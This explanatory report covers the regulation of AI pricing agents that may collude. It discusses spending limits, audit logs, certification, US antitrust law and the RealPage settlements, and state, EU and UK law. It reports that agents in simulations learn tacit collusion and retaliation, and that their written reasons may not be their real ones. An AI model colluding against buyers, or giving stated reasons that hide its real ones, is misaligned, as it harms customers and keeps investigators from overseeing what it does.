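A spending limit caps what a principal can lose to a bad purchase or a manipulative seller, but the agent can still overpay within the limit. A list of approved sellers makes it harder for new sellers to find customers. These effects are inferred from how the two restrictions work, not from experiments.

A spending limit can slow an arms race only if rivals have one too. In the contest between two buyers for $100, each can expect to gain $25 after spending if neither has a limit, or $40 if both spend only $10. But if just one of them sets a limit of $10, the other does best by spending about $21.60, and the first can expect to gain only about $21.60. Buyers who agree on a shared limit may be colluding against sellers, so a marketplace would have to set it independently.

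Logs of the prices, messages and instructions an agent receives would help investigators find out why prices are high. Investigators could use them to recreate a past market and force one seller to undercut the others, as Tran and Yu did in simulations. But agents can hide what they mean, and the reasons they write down may not be the real ones. The logs would also contain the information sellers need to collude, so only investigators should be able to read them.

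Certification would require agents to pass tests before they can set prices. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* proposes both logs and certification, but doesn't present either as a proven remedy. A certificate for the model alone would mean little, because one sentence in a prompt can cut prices by more than half. The certificate would also have to cover the prompt and the likely rivals, and expire when any of the three changed. The cost would fall hardest on small sellers, since a $1,000 test would use up the revenue from 100,000 one-cent pages.

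### Why antitrust law usually needs an agreement

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A seller that sees a rival's public price and independently decides not to undercut it has made no agreement, even if both charge far more than they would under competition. Courts have good reason to be cautious about punishing this, because competing sellers also watch each other's prices, and a judge who ordered a seller to charge less would have to decide what the right price was. Section 2, which covers monopolisation, is a poor fit when no single seller dominates.

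This leaves a gap for AI agents that learn to retaliate without exchanging messages. The law can reach explicit collusion more easily, since agents that tell each other what to charge leave evidence of communication. But a court would still have to decide whether the agents' messages amount to an agreement between principals who never saw them. In a 2026 review cited by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Idowu and others call this the attribution problem. They also warn that agents can change identity, and that harmful collusion is hard to separate from useful cooperation.

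### The RealPage case

The best-known US case about pricing software concerns RealPage, which sells a program that recommends apartment rents to landlords. According to Baker McKenzie (2025), the government sued in 2024 under Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act, alleging that the program used confidential data from competing landlords. Unlike independent agents that read public prices, these landlords all had contracts with one company that received their data.

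The Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025 with these main terms:

- The software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only when it is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for areas smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

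A monitor will check RealPage's compliance with the settlement for three years (Reuters (2025), *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*). The law firm Reed Smith says the settlement lasts seven years, though the government can shorten it to four. RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, according to Newsday. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon (2026), *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

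In a separate lawsuit by renters, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements on 15 October 2026 worth $359.9 million from 41 landlords and property managers, who deny wrongdoing. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the settlements don't cover RealPage and that the lawsuit against it and the remaining defendants continues, although Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, presents the settlements as the end of the case. Several states are pursuing their own claims and argue that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage doesn't end them, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

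None of these settlements decides whether the software broke the law. Critics quoted by Common Dreams object that competitors can fix prices with public data, which the federal settlement doesn't restrict. Because x402 prices are public, a rule modelled on the settlement would stop data sellers from sharing confidential sales figures through a common pricing service, but not stop their agents from watching each other's prices.

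### State, EU and UK law

Some states have gone further. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, applies to pricing algorithms that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data, whether or not the data is confidential. It bans using them as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans forcing others to adopt the prices an algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier to bring a case. A law New York passed in 2025 is narrower and covers only software that coordinates housing rents between landlords.

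California's law still permits some tacit collusion. Two data sellers might use the same language model to set prices, and a court might consider the model a common pricing algorithm. But the law wouldn't prohibit them from using it unless there was an agreement or coercion.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. These practices include looser forms of coordination, but they usually require some contact between the firms, and each firm remains free to adapt to what its competitors do. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, a Lithuanian booking system had told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be liable unless they distanced themselves from it. The European Commission also warned in its 2023 guidelines that competitors can break the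 law by sharing sensitive information through a common algorithm.

UK law has a similar ban. In 2016, the Competition and Markets Authority fined a seller of posters that had agreed with a competitor not to undercut it on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The authority can also investigate a whole market and order changes without proving an agreement. Its predecessor used the same kind of power against cement producers. This makes UK law better suited to dealing with tacit collusion, although the investigations are slow and would be hard to justify for a market as small as today's.

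### New rules now or after more evidence

Liu and colleagues argue for acting early, because agents and businesses adapt to a market's first rules and then find it expensive to change. Field evidence also takes years to arrive. Pricing software spread among German petrol stations in 2017, but the main study of its effects appeared in 2024. The renters' lawsuits began in 2022, and the court approved payment only four years later.

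The possible losses are still only a few thousand dollars a month, and several plausible remedies had bad side effects in simulations. Instructions not to collude pushed prices almost down to cost, and stabilising agents kept them well above it. Rules that are expensive to follow could also discourage new sellers, whose entry helps counter collusion.

It is better to start with rules that are cheap and easy to reverse. Theory and simulations support a ban on sharing confidential prices through a common service, and the ban would cost honest sellers little. Requiring larger sellers to keep private logs would help researchers collect the missing field evidence. Compulsory certification and rules about which models sellers may use are harder to justify, because they would be expensive and the evidence for them comes from a few simulated markets.
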